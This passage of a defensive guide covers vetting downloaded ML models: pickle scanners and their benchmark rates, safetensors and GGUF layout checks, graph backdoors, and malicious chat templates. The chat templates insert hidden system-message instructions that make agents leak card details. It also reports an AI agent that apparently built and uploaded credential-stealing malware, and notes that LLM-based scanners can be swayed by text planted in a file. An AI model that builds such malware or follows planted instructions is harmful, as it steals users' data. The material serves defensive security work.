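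An insider could alter a model between training and signing. CoSAI therefore advises publishers to sign as early as possible and to add another attestation at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature alone would not reveal an earlier change.

A signature from an established company still deserves more trust than one from an anonymous account. The company has a reputation to lose and customers can hold it responsible, which makes a deliberate backdoor less likely. The signature is much weaker evidence against poisoned training data, which the company may not have noticed, so the gate should test the weights of signed models too.

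## Checking files that can run code when loaded

A team can use a signature to check who supplied a file, but not what will happen when a program opens it. Opening a pickle runs instructions that the publisher wrote, and a few other formats can run code in less obvious ways. The gate has to scan these files before any library loads them, to check whether they do anything besides rebuild a model.

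### A pickle, one opcode at a time

Python rebuilds a pickled object with a small interpreter that keeps its intermediate results on a stack, with the newest item on top. This 27-byte pickle prints the word "hello":

| Opcode and contents | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL` `builtins print` | Imports Python's `print` function | `print` |
| `MARK` | Marks where the arguments begin | `print`, marker |
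| `UNICODE` `hello` | Adds a piece of text | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| `TUPLE` | Packs everything above the marker into one set of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those arguments | the function's result |
| `STOP` | Returns the top item to the program that loaded the file | empty |

Python prints the word when it runs `REDUCE`, before the loading program gets anything back. Chhabria's test pickle works the same way but calls `os.system` instead of `print`.

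Harmless model files also import functions and call them. A typical PyTorch weight file imports a function that rebuilds tensors and calls it once for each tensor, passing in the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers. So a scanner cannot treat an import followed by a call as a sign of an attack. It has to check which function the file imports and, ideally, what the file does with it.

A scanner can read the example with Python's `pickletools` module, which lists the opcodes and their arguments without executing them. The scanner finds `GLOBAL` and looks up the name it contains, `builtins.print`, in a list. It never executes `REDUCE`, so it never calls `print`. Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, can also rebuild equivalent Python source from the opcodes, which helps people review suspicious files.

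Other pickles take more work to scan. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risky opcodes into those that import something, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. One import opcode, `STACK_GLOBAL`, takes the name of its import from the stack, so a scanner has to track text that earlier opcodes put there. Extension opcodes contain only a number, which Python looks up in a table of registered names.

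### Forbidden imports and permitted imports

Protect AI's ModelScan raises an alert if a file contains an import on its forbidden list. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both a forbidden list and a permitted list, and also warns about imports on neither list.

An attacker can get past a scanner that looks for forbidden functions by using one that isn't on its list. Trail of Bits did this with a malicious pickle uploaded to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there didn't flag it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ModelScan on 84 malicious and 252 clean models. ModelScan missed nine of the malicious models (10.7%) and flagged 16 of the clean ones (6.3%). Five of the nine used functions missing from ModelScan's list, and three fetched a further payload while loading.

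Adding more names to the blocklist catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models. For example, attackers can use Python's `getattr` function, which looks up a named part of an object, to reach a dangerous function, but the popular YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild their layers. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 recent model files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", most of them YOLO models, and found no malicious behaviour in any of them.

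The same team built a benchmark of 92 malicious and 959 clean files. PickleScan caught every malicious file it managed to scan, but it also flagged 28.7% of the clean ones. At that rate, someone who receives 100 clean pickles would have to review about 29 of them, and after that many false alarms, reviewers may start to approve flagged files without checking them.

Fickling takes the opposite approach and permits only the imports on its list. Its developer, Trail of Bits, accepts an import if the import cannot run code, read or change parts of objects, obtain other Python objects or start another round of unpickling. The company built the list from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories, most of which used the same few imports. It then tested Fickling on clean files and on malicious files it had made by injecting payloads into clean ones. Fickling caught all the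 malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones.

Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5% of their clean files, a very different result from the one Trail of Bits got. They blame a default list that permits only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`. Trail of Bits had tested a list made specially for machine-learning files, so the two teams probably used different settings. A team that installs Fickling should find out which list is active before relying on either figure.

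PyTorch's `weights_only` mode, the default since version 2.6, also uses an allowlist, but enforces it while loading the file. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of the 252 clean ones (37.7%).

### Judging a file by its library, its opcodes or its behaviour

Different libraries need different imports, so a single list for all models will tend to refuse or permit too much. Kellas and colleagues' system, PickleBall, derives a separate policy from each library's source code.

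PickleBall starts with the library's model class. If the class has its own method for saving itself to a pickle, PickleBall allows pickle files to import and call the function that the method names, then examines the types of that function's arguments. Otherwise, it allows them to import the class but not call it, then examines the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes. It stops when no new classes remain.

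For the 16 libraries in the study, the policies permit between 767 and 1,816 imports but let a file call only 61 to 64 functions. PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle module during loading and enforces the policy. It substitutes a placeholder for each forbidden import and raises an error only if something uses the placeholder. A model can therefore still load when the forbidden item is, for example, a leftover record of the training settings.

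PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models and correctly loaded 201 of the 252 clean ones, a false positive rate of 20.2%. YOLOv11 models accounted for 36 of the 51 failures, largely because they refer to the library's functions by inconsistent names. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds, although the researchers first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand.

Ohayon and colleagues point out that PickleBall will treat an attacker's functions as legitimate if the attacker has tampered with the library. A file could also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no attack that did so.

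SafePickle, the detector that Ohayon and colleagues built, ignores the names of the imports. It counts how often each opcode occurs and divides by the total:

f_i = n_i / Σ_j n_j

Here n_i is the number of times opcode i appears in the file. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns from labelled files which mixtures of opcodes tend to be malicious. On the collection that the team also used to test ClamAV, it caught 87.5% of the malicious files in the test portion and flagged 3.1% of the clean ones.

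When the researchers applied the same classifier to PickleBall's collection, it did much worse on clean files, flagging 39.2% of them, and caught 93.0% of the malicious ones. On that collection, PickleScan flagged about 7% of the clean files and caught 97.2% of the malicious ones.

Ohayon and colleagues still rank SafePickle above PickleBall there, with an F1 score of 81% against 76%. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms. However, the detection and false positive rates they publish for SafePickle imply an F1 score below 60%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. They also leave open how well the classifier would detect files from an attacker who deliberately adjusts the mix of opcodes.

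DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, tries to establish what a file does with each import. It works in four steps:

1. It lets the machine-learning library find the pickle inside the model file, as it would during normal loading, and intercepts the pickle before the library runs it.
2. It steps through the opcodes, but puts a symbol in place of any import that is not on a list of safe ones, and records every later call or change that involves the symbol.
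3. It discards the routine steps and keeps those that lead to a risky operation.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which judges whether they fit the ordinary rebuilding of a model.

In one malicious model from Hugging Face, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two. The file imported `eval`, which runs text as code, and called it on text the attacker had supplied. In a YOLO model, the record showed `getattr` fetching an ordinary method of a detection layer, and DITTO passed the file.

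DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in the benchmark and wrongly flagged an average of seven of the 959 clean ones (0.7%). It took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the older scanners. Its detection results are the best so far, but the same team built DITTO and the benchmark, and zero misses in 92 files is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%.

The language model is the least predictable part of DITTO, which normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano instead. All 24 missed files were demonstrations that run a command without doing real damage. DITTO made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. In seven of DITTO's 20 false alarms over three runs, the verdict contradicted the language model's own reasoning.

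An attacker can also put text in the file to try to influence the language model. DITTO resisted one such attempt in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed. A team that uses DITTO should keep the language model at one version and repeat its tests whenever that version changes.

### How far to trust the published rates

| Tool | Tested by, and on what | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged or refused |
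|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious, 252 clean | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious, 959 clean | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues: same benchmark | 100% | 28.7% |
| PickleScan | Ohayon and colleagues: 79 malicious, 648 clean | 97.5% | 100% |
| Fickling | Trail of Bits: clean files, and copies with injected payloads | 100% | 1% |
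| Fickling | Qin and colleagues: same benchmark | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | Kellas and colleagues: same collection | 100% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues: same collection | 100% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle | Ohayon and colleagues: their own collection | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| SafePickle | Ohayon and colleagues: PickleBall's collection | 93.0% | 39.2% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues: same benchmark | 100% | 0.7% |

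Qin and colleagues calculated the older scanners' rates only from the files each one could scan. PickleScan and Fickling failed on fewer than 2% of the benchmark, but ModelScan failed on 20.7%. A deployment check that let such files through would miss more attacks than the table's rates suggest, and one that held them would leave more files to review.

The same tool can also produce contradictory results on nearly the same files. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6.3% of the clean models in their PickleBall collection. When Ohayon and colleagues ran it on that collection, it flagged every clean file. The most likely explanation is that the two groups ran the tool or interpreted its output differently. A team can avoid this uncertainty by running the exact version and settings it plans to use on a sample of models its staff have requested.

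### Why scanners miss malicious files

Gaps in a forbidden list explain many of the misses, but even a scanner with a perfect list would miss a malicious pickle it never found. Some scanners use a file's name to decide whether it contains a pickle. If the name suggests another format, the scanner may skip a file that the loading library would open as a pickle.

A scanner can also parse a file differently from the library that loads it. Machine-learning libraries accept pickles inside several kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner that does not unpack them the same way never reaches the opcodes. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven such files, and none of the three could scan any of them. Ohayon and colleagues recreated nine files from the same earlier research. SafePickle detected all nine, while the older scanners generally succeeded only on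 plain pickles.

Even a completed scan can miss a dangerous file. ModelScan reported no problem in two files that a scanner can recognize as dangerous only by tracking the effects of earlier instructions. In one of the nine models it missed in the PickleBall study, ModelScan stopped reading at the first end marker, although more instructions followed.

A gate can reduce these risks by identifying each file's type from its contents and holding any file that the scanner skipped or could not finish scanning. It should also compare the scanner's list of pickles with the files that the loading library would open.

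### The scanners on Hugging Face

In 2025 Digregorio and colleagues tested whether the scanners on Hugging Face would catch attacks that exploited six flaws they had found in model-loading software. Three of the flaws were in Keras and three in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded the exploits several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, they also uploaded Keras models, some with no custom code, some with harmless custom code and some with malicious custom code.

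PickleScan detected none of the exploits. One was an ordinary malicious pickle with a Skops extension, which PickleScan classified as "not a pickle". When the researchers uploaded the same file with other extensions, PickleScan recognised it under some but not others. ClamAV reported no issue in any of the files.

The commercial scanners did better, but their results were inconsistent. Only Protect AI's scanner detected the first Keras exploit, but it missed a malicious Keras model that JFrog's scanner caught. Both scanners flagged Keras models whose custom code did nothing. JFrog's scan of another Keras exploit never finished, even after the researchers uploaded the file again.

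Hugging Face displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns, so one scanner can catch what another misses, but any scanner's false alarm is also passed on. Two of the Skops exploits were labeled "Safe" because no scanner supported the format. Protect AI returned "No issue" for them, and JFrog returned "not a model".

The test covered only about a dozen files, too few to give reliable detection rates. But it shows that a gate cannot treat the hub's "Safe" label as evidence that anyone has examined a file. A gate's own scanners should report unsupported formats separately, and the gate should hold those files.

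### Keras layers and computation graphs

A `.keras` file is a ZIP archive that describes the model's layers in JSON. Most layers refer to standard code in the Keras library, but a Lambda layer wraps the developer's own Python function, such as one that rescales an image. Keras can store this function in the file as compiled Python code, which can run when somebody loads the model.

Keras has a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, that blocks these functions. Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras silently ignored the setting for files in its older HDF5 format. The developers fixed this in version 3.11.3. Google's security team told the researchers that it did not consider `safe_mode` reliable enough to be a security boundary, and that "models are code". Old versions also remain common. Even after version 3.9 fixed an earlier flaw, several 2.x versions from 2023 had more downloads than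 most newer releases.

The gate should therefore read the list of layers itself and hold any model that contains a Lambda layer or refers to functions outside Keras. Some of these models will be harmless, as the false alarms on Hugging Face show, so someone will have to read the function or ask the publisher for a version without it.

TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a model as a computation graph, a set of connected operations that data passes through. Most are arithmetic, but TensorFlow also has operations that read or write files. Digregorio and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues showing that a model can be built to misuse TensorFlow's functions to access files and the network. The misuse happens when the model processes an input, so a test that only loads the model will miss it.

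ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, limits a model to a predefined set of operators, although external libraries can add more. For both formats, the gate can list the operators in a model's graph, admit the model if all of them are known to be purely computational, and hold it otherwise. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through either format, so pickles deserve attention first, but checking the operators takes little effort.

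### Code in the repository

A repository can also supply its malicious code as ordinary Python files, and the `trust_remote_code` setting has not always stopped that code from running without consent. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports a flaw in Transformers that let a malicious model run code with the setting off. Zaban and Shani describe similar flaws in Diffusers, which they say is installed about 200,000 times a day.

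In November 2026, JFrog found a campaign that used both repository code and pickles. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" on November 24. The model contained no real weights. Its configuration directed Transformers to the attacker's Python files, so anyone who loaded it with `trust_remote_code` on would run them before the library read any weights. Two pickle files contained the same malicious code, and the chat template contained another attempt to run code on the host.

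The code collected passwords and keys from the machine's environment and any access token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers. It sent them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face through the site's normal upload interface. A company that allows its servers to connect to Hugging Face might not notice this traffic.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. JFrog did not identify the person directing the agent.

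Five hours later, the same account published a second model, "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weight files. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The attack depended entirely on Python code, and the repository contained no pickle for a pickle scanner to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no evidence of real victims.

PyTorch's `weights_only` mode would have blocked the pickles in the first model, but it has no effect on repository code. A simple inspection of either repository would have revealed several reasons for suspicion. A model without weights is useless, so the gate can reject it automatically. Transformers already includes the Llama and Mistral architectures, so an ordinary fine-tune of either doesn't need custom code.

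For other models, the gate should find every Python file and every entry in the configuration that refers to one. Somebody should read the code before the gate admits the model, and the gate should record the code's digest so that a later change triggers another review. If the configuration refers to code in a different repository, the team has to fetch, pin and review that too.

ThreatRoundup also recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads to it. That would have stopped this theft even if every scanner had missed the code.

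### Refuse, convert or permit only listed imports

Refusing pickles is the simplest policy and is becoming easier to adopt. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues applied a similar download threshold to repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickles in 9.3%. The second survey left out older repositories, so the figures do not measure a fall in overall use. They do suggest that refusing pickles rules out far fewer models for a team that mostly wants recent ones.

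The gate can refuse a pickle without refusing the whole repository. Many publishers provide the same weights in safetensors and keep the pickle for older software, so the gate can download only the safetensors copy. Fine-tuned language models sometimes come with a small pickle that records the training settings. The team can delete this file because the model runs without it.

Refusing all pickle files mainly burdens teams that use older or more specialised models. In the PickleBall study, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickles. A blanket refusal may also tempt staff to bypass the checks and download such a model themselves.

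Converting these models to safetensors lets the team keep more of them available. The team should load the pickle on a disposable machine with no credentials or network connection, trying PyTorch's `weights_only` mode first and loading the file without restrictions only if that fails. It should then write the weights to a safetensors file, copy only that file off the machine and destroy the machine. A payload that ran during the conversion could have altered the weights, so the new file still has to go through the remaining checks.

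A pickle may be malicious even if nothing suspicious happened during the conversion. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelTracer, a tool that loads each model and checks for particular system calls, and it missed 40 of the 84 malicious models. The isolation therefore has to protect the organisation even when the monitoring detects nothing.

Converting a model to safetensors takes engineering time and does not work for every model. The format stores only the weights, so the team also needs trustworthy code for the architecture, and a model that depends on other pickled Python objects may not run without them. The converted file needs its own record and signature, as a quantized copy does.

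Allowing only listed imports lets the team keep the original file, but someone has to maintain the list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles and found that 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that PyTorch's default list would refuse. PickleBall can load some of these models, as long as the team knows which library made the model and generates a new policy when that library changes.

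Anything added to an allowlist is permitted in every later file checked against that list. If a reviewer permits `getattr` so that one YOLO model will load, an attacker's file can use it too. Each addition should therefore apply only to one library or, better, to one file identified by its digest.

Most organisations would do well to refuse pickles by default, convert the models they have good reason to use, and keep allowlists for the few they cannot convert. Scanners are still useful because they can catch a malicious file before anyone spends time converting it. But a clean scan should not be enough to let a pickle load on a production machine.

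## Checking file structure, tensor names and chat templates

Once the team refuses or converts pickles, it is left mostly with safetensors and GGUF files. These formats hold no instructions for Python to run, but they can still be dangerous. A malformed header can crash or exploit the program that reads it, the space after the weights can hold malware, and a malicious chat template can give the model instructions that the user never sees. The gate can check for all of these without loading the model.

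### The layout of a safetensors file

A safetensors file has three parts, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes hold a number, N. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON (a common text format for structured data), and the rest of the file is the tensors' values. For a file with a single tensor called `w`, the header could be:

`{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[4096,4096],"data_offsets":[0,33554432]}}`

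`F16` means each value takes up 16 bits, or two bytes. The two offsets mark where the tensor's data begins and ends, counted from the end of the header.

A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 values at two bytes each must occupy 33,554,432 bytes, which matches the difference between the offsets. If the second offset were 40,000,000, the offsets would not match the shape and data type in the header, and the gate should reject the file.

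The gate can also calculate how long the file should be. This header has 69 characters, and the official library adds three spaces to bring it to a multiple of eight. The file should be 8 + 72 + 33,554,432 = 33,554,512 bytes. If it is 34,000,000 bytes, the extra 445,488 bytes belong to no tensor.

The official library makes these checks when it opens a file. Its source code, Safetensors' *tensor.rs*, refuses a file unless:

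- the header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes and fits inside the file
- the first tensor starts at offset 0 and each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends, which rules out overlaps and gaps
- each tensor's shape and type match the number of bytes it occupies
- the last tensor ends at the end of the file.

The code also rejects dimensions so large that multiplying them would overflow. Without this check, an attacker could choose huge dimensions whose product wraps around to a small number and appears to match.

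### Data after the last tensor

The safetensors library did not always check where the last tensor ended. In March 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired Trail of Bits to audit the library. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that the library would accept a safetensors file with extra data appended to it.

This made it possible to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. The auditors made safetensors files that were also valid Keras models, PDFs, ZIP archives or TensorFlow data files. An attacker could use a polyglot to get a malicious Keras model past a check that reads the file as safetensors and finds only harmless tensors.

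Hugging Face changed the library to refuse files with extra data at the end, and the auditors confirmed the fix on April 26, 2023. They counted nine of their ten findings as resolved. The unresolved finding was that the library accepts tensors with no values, which it must do because PyTorch produces them. The format's documentation now requires every byte of the data section to belong to a tensor.

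The gate should still run the check itself, because the fix protects only programs that use the official library. Hugging Face's *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes an independent parser that can read past the end of its memory when a tensor's shape and offsets don't match. That parser has a validation function, but a program can load a file without calling it.

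Dahlgren and colleagues point out that duplicate names in the header could lead two programs to load different tensors from the same file, because some JSON parsers keep the first duplicate and others keep the last. The scanner might then inspect one set of weights while the production server runs another. The documentation forbids duplicate names but warns that some parsers may accept them, so the gate should reject any file that contains them.

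A team can test its scanner on LayerFault's *safetensors trailing data*, a harmless file with extra bytes after its last tensor. If the scanner passes the file, it isn't checking where the data ends.

### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file opens with the letters "GGUF", a version number, and counts of the tensors and metadata entries. According to Mintlify, the metadata comes next, followed by a list of the tensors, padding and the weights. Each item in the list gives a tensor's name, its dimensions (up to four), its type and its offset. The offset must be a multiple of the file's alignment, which is 32 bytes by default.

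The list does not include the tensors' sizes, so the gate has to calculate them from the shapes and types. Quantized types store weights in blocks, and the 4-bit type Q4_0 packs 32 weights into each 18-byte block. A tensor of 4,096 by 4,096 weights therefore takes up 524,288 blocks, or 9,437,184 bytes, a little over a quarter of its size at 16 bits.

Firefox's code for loading GGUF files, viewable on Searchfox, rejects duplicate metadata keys and tensor names, impossible dimensions and unknown types. It also requires each tensor to start exactly where the previous one ends, after padding. But it does not check that the file ends after the last tensor. Düzgün notes that other programs that run GGUF models, including llama.cpp, also ignore any data after it.

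The gate therefore has to calculate where the file should end by adding the start of the data section, the offset of the last tensor and the size of that tensor, then rounding up to the alignment. It should hold any file that continues past this point. It should also check that the padding between tensors contains only zeros, since an attacker could hide a small amount of data there.

The trailing data does nothing when the model loads. Another program or a person has to extract it, so it is less urgent than a malicious pickle. But ordinary models don't need it, and Düzgün found Windows malware there in two models on Hugging Face in November 2026.

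### Checking tensor names and shapes

A file can pass every size check and still contain tensors that do not belong in the model. To find them, the gate needs to compare the tensors in the file with the ones the architecture should have:

1. Read the architecture and its dimensions from the configuration or the GGUF metadata.
2. Generate the expected names and shapes from a trusted copy of the architecture's code.
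3. Read the actual names and shapes from the headers of all the weight files.
4. List every tensor that is missing, extra or the wrong shape.

The second step needs little memory, because libraries such as PyTorch can build an empty model with tensor names and shapes but no weights. The gate should not use custom code from the repository to build this model, since the publisher would then control both lists.

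Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, makes a convenient example. It has 32 layers, represents each token as 4,096 numbers, expands them to 11,008 inside each layer and has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With GGUF names, where N is the layer's number, the expected tensors are:

| Tensors | Shape | Number in the model |
|---|---|---|
| `token_embd.weight` | 4,096 × 32,000 | 1 |
| `blk.N.attn_norm.weight` and `blk.N.ffn_norm.weight` | 4,096 | 64 |
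| `blk.N.attn_q.weight`, and the same for `attn_k`, `attn_v` and `attn_output` | 4,096 × 4,096 | 128 |
| `blk.N.ffn_gate.weight` and `blk.N.ffn_up.weight` | 4,096 × 11,008 | 64 |
| `blk.N.ffn_down.weight` | 11,008 × 4,096 | 32 |
| `output_norm.weight` | 4,096 | 1 |
| `output.weight` | 4,096 × 32,000 | 1 |

Each of the 32 layers has nine tensors, and three more are outside the layers, so the total is 32 × 9 + 3 = 291. A loading log in LangChain's *llama2 chat* shows 291 tensors for a 4-bit copy of the chat version. The team can also check the total number of weights, which should be 6,738,415,616 given the tensor shapes.

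Other architectures need different lists. For example, many newer models share key and value tensors between attention heads, which makes `attn_k` and `attn_v` narrower. In a model of the same width with 32 attention heads but eight key-value heads, those two tensors should each be 4,096 × 1,024. Names also differ between formats, so the gate has to translate them before comparing them. The tensor named `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF is usually `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in a safetensors file.

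Some scanners already do some of these checks. c4nary, an open-source auditor for GGUF files, compares the declared number of layers with the tensor list, and the declared widths and vocabulary size with the tensors' shapes. mlab-sh's *assay* identifies the architecture from the tensors and can list tensors added, removed or reshaped relative to a trusted copy.

### Harmless and suspicious mismatches

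Many mismatches have harmless causes. Llama models encode each token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation at fixed frequencies, and some older exports store these frequencies in every layer. For example, one weight index on Hugging Face lists `model.layers.0.self_attn.rotary_emb.inv_freq` among the usual tensors. A Llama-2-7B export that stores the frequencies in all 32 layers has 323 tensors instead of 291.

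These extra tensors, known as rotary buffers, are easy to verify because training does not change them. The frequencies follow the formula

f_i = b^(−2i/d)

where b is a constant in the model's settings, d is the width of an attention head and i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. For Llama-2-7B, b is 10,000 and d is 128, so each buffer should contain 64 known numbers. If the stored numbers match, apart from rounding, the gate can ignore the buffers. An unexpected value deserves attention, because a program that uses the stored buffer would handle positions differently.

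Software can also require buffers that a newer export has left out. In *LLAMA 13B Sagemaker deployment inv_freq error*, MikahDang describes a Llama 2 model that had no rotary buffers after its fine-tuned changes were merged in, although the deployment software required them. A missing buffer is therefore not evidence of tampering, but a missing attention tensor would be a reason to reject the file.

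In other cases, only the names differ. When mlab-sh's tool compared GPT-2 with its fine-tune DialoGPT, it had to remove a prefix from 160 tensor names before they matched. One copy also listed the output layer as a separate tensor, although it held the same values as the token embeddings. Fine-tuners also often add a few tokens to the vocabulary, which makes the embedding and output tensors slightly larger.

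Suppose instead that a repository offers an ordinary Llama-2-7B fine-tune with 293 tensors, including two extra ones named `blk.17.side_in.weight`, with shape 4,096 × 16, and `blk.17.side_out.weight`, with shape 16 × 4,096. Llama has no tensors with these names, and they are not a buffer that the team can recompute. Their shapes would suit a small additional module that takes the output of layer 17, transforms it and adds the result back. The standard Llama code would not use such a module, but custom code in the repository could. The gate should hold the model until someone finds out what the tensors are for.

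Tensor names containing `lora_A` or `lora_B` usually come from a leftover adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product modifies one of the model's larger matrices. The publisher may have forgotten to merge it into the model. But one program might apply the adapter while another ignores it, so the team could test one version of the model and deploy the other. The team should decide which version it wants and save a file containing only that version.

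The tensor list can also expose a false claim about the architecture. If the model card lists Llama-2-7B but the file has 363 tensors, 40 layers and a width of 5,120, the model matches Llama-2-13B. Comparing the tensors with the model's own configuration won't catch this if the configuration also lists 40 layers and the same width, so the gate should also compare the configuration with the official one for the declared base model.

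### Why changed weights keep the same names

Training a backdoor into Llama-2-7B, like ordinary fine-tuning, can leave the file length and the names, shapes, types and offsets of all 291 tensors unchanged.

This is true even if the attacker uses an adapter. With W for an original 4,096 × 4,096 tensor, and B and A for adapter matrices of 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, merging produces

W′ = W + BA

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the merged tensor W′ can replace W in the file under the same name. The file then no longer contains separate adapter tensors. Ordinary fine-tunes are merged the same way, so a missing adapter is not suspicious.

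A test that mlab-sh published shows that a model's weights can change without changing its structure. The developer multiplied weights in one layer of a copy of GPT-2 by four. All 160 tensors still matched the original in name and shape, and the tool found no structural differences. It detected the change only by comparing the weight values. c4nary's documentation accordingly lists weight backdoors among the things it cannot catch.

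A clean tensor list rules out added modules but is almost no evidence against a backdoor in the existing weights. The check is still worth running because it takes little compute and produces a reliable list of matching tensors for the later comparison of weights.

### Backdoors in a computation graph

In formats that store a computation graph, such as ONNX and SavedModel, the graph itself can contain a backdoor. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, demonstrated this in 2024 with a technique it calls ShadowLogic. The attacker adds operations to the graph that check the input for a trigger and replace the output if the trigger is present.

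For example, an attacker could modify an image classifier so that a small red square in one corner makes it label any picture "safe". The added operations inspect the pixels in that corner and set t to 1 if they find the square and 0 otherwise. They then calculate

output = t × (attacker's answer) + (1 − t) × (normal answer)

Without the square, t is 0 and the model behaves normally. The attacker doesn't need to retrain anything and can leave the original weights unchanged, so comparing them with the clean model's weights could reveal no difference.

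A graph backdoor can be built from comparisons, multiplication and addition, so it can pass a check that looks only for operations that access files or run code. Promptfoo's ModelAudit checks ONNX files for custom operators, references to outside files and tensors of the wrong size, none of which this attack needs.

The gate has to examine how the operations connect. It can export a graph from the official model with the same software and compare it with the submitted file's graph. Different software versions may combine or rearrange operations, so an exact match is unlikely. The most suspicious difference is a path from the raw input to the final output that bypasses the model's normal layers. Comparison and selection operations alone are weak evidence of a backdoor, because language models use them to keep each token from attending to later ones.

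Discarding the supplied graph is usually easier. If the publisher also offers the weights in safetensors, the team can load them into trusted architecture code and export its own ONNX file. This removes any operations the attacker added. Safetensors and GGUF files don't store a graph, so an attacker who publishes only those formats would need custom code to add such operations.

### What a malicious chat template can do

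Fogel and colleagues tested their malicious chat templates on eighteen models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran every model with both the original and the malicious template, each with and without the trigger phrase. This design separates the effect of the template from any effect of the phrase.

The trigger in the factual test was "please answer precisely", which an ordinary user might well type. Each model answered 500 questions per condition. With both the malicious template and the trigger, Llama-3.1-70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly. The other conditions changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points.

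The team also made models insert a link chosen by the attacker and tested whether the template could take over agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). The agents' tasks came from AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents.

| Test | Without the trigger | With the malicious template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly, average | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers containing the attacker's link, in plain view | about 0% | 90% |
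| Answers containing the link in a hidden comment | about 0% | 81% |
| Answers containing the link in encoded form | about 0% | 67% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, Mistral-8B | at most 0.8% | 60.9% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8% | 68.9% |
| Agent carries out the attacker's task, Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8% | 19.2% |

In most of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so its lower attack success rate doesn't mean that it recognised the attack. When the attack succeeded, the model explicitly prioritised the hidden instruction in its reasoning.

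In a demonstration with a shopping agent, the template activated when the agent reached a page that asked for a card number. In all four runs that reached this page, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three runs that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing to the server.

Changing the software that runs the model does not stop the attack. The team repeated it with three models on four popular programs, and the success rate varied by less than five percentage points on average. Defences that filter documents or tool results also failed, because the template puts the malicious instruction in the system message, where the operator's own rules normally go. One defence reduced the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2% on a second benchmark, but it also stopped the agent from completing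 any legitimate tasks.

The researchers uploaded several of these models to Hugging Face, and the site's completed scan of one of them raised no warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither committed to a fix.

### Comparing a template with the official one

The gate first has to find every copy of the chat template. GGUF files store it in their metadata under `tokenizer.chat_template`, and other repositories usually keep it in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. A repository may contain copies that differ, so the team needs to know which one its software will use.

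The gate should then compare each copy line by line with the template in the original developer's repository, at a fixed revision. Fogel and colleagues' backdoor adds fewer than ten lines to templates that may be hundreds of lines long. A reader could easily overlook the added lines in the full text, but a comparison shows only the lines that changed.

This method does not depend on recognising malicious code, so it works even if the attacker has disguised the trigger. It also works better than running the template on a few sample conversations, because a malicious template can produce exactly the same text as the original unless a conversation contains the trigger phrase.

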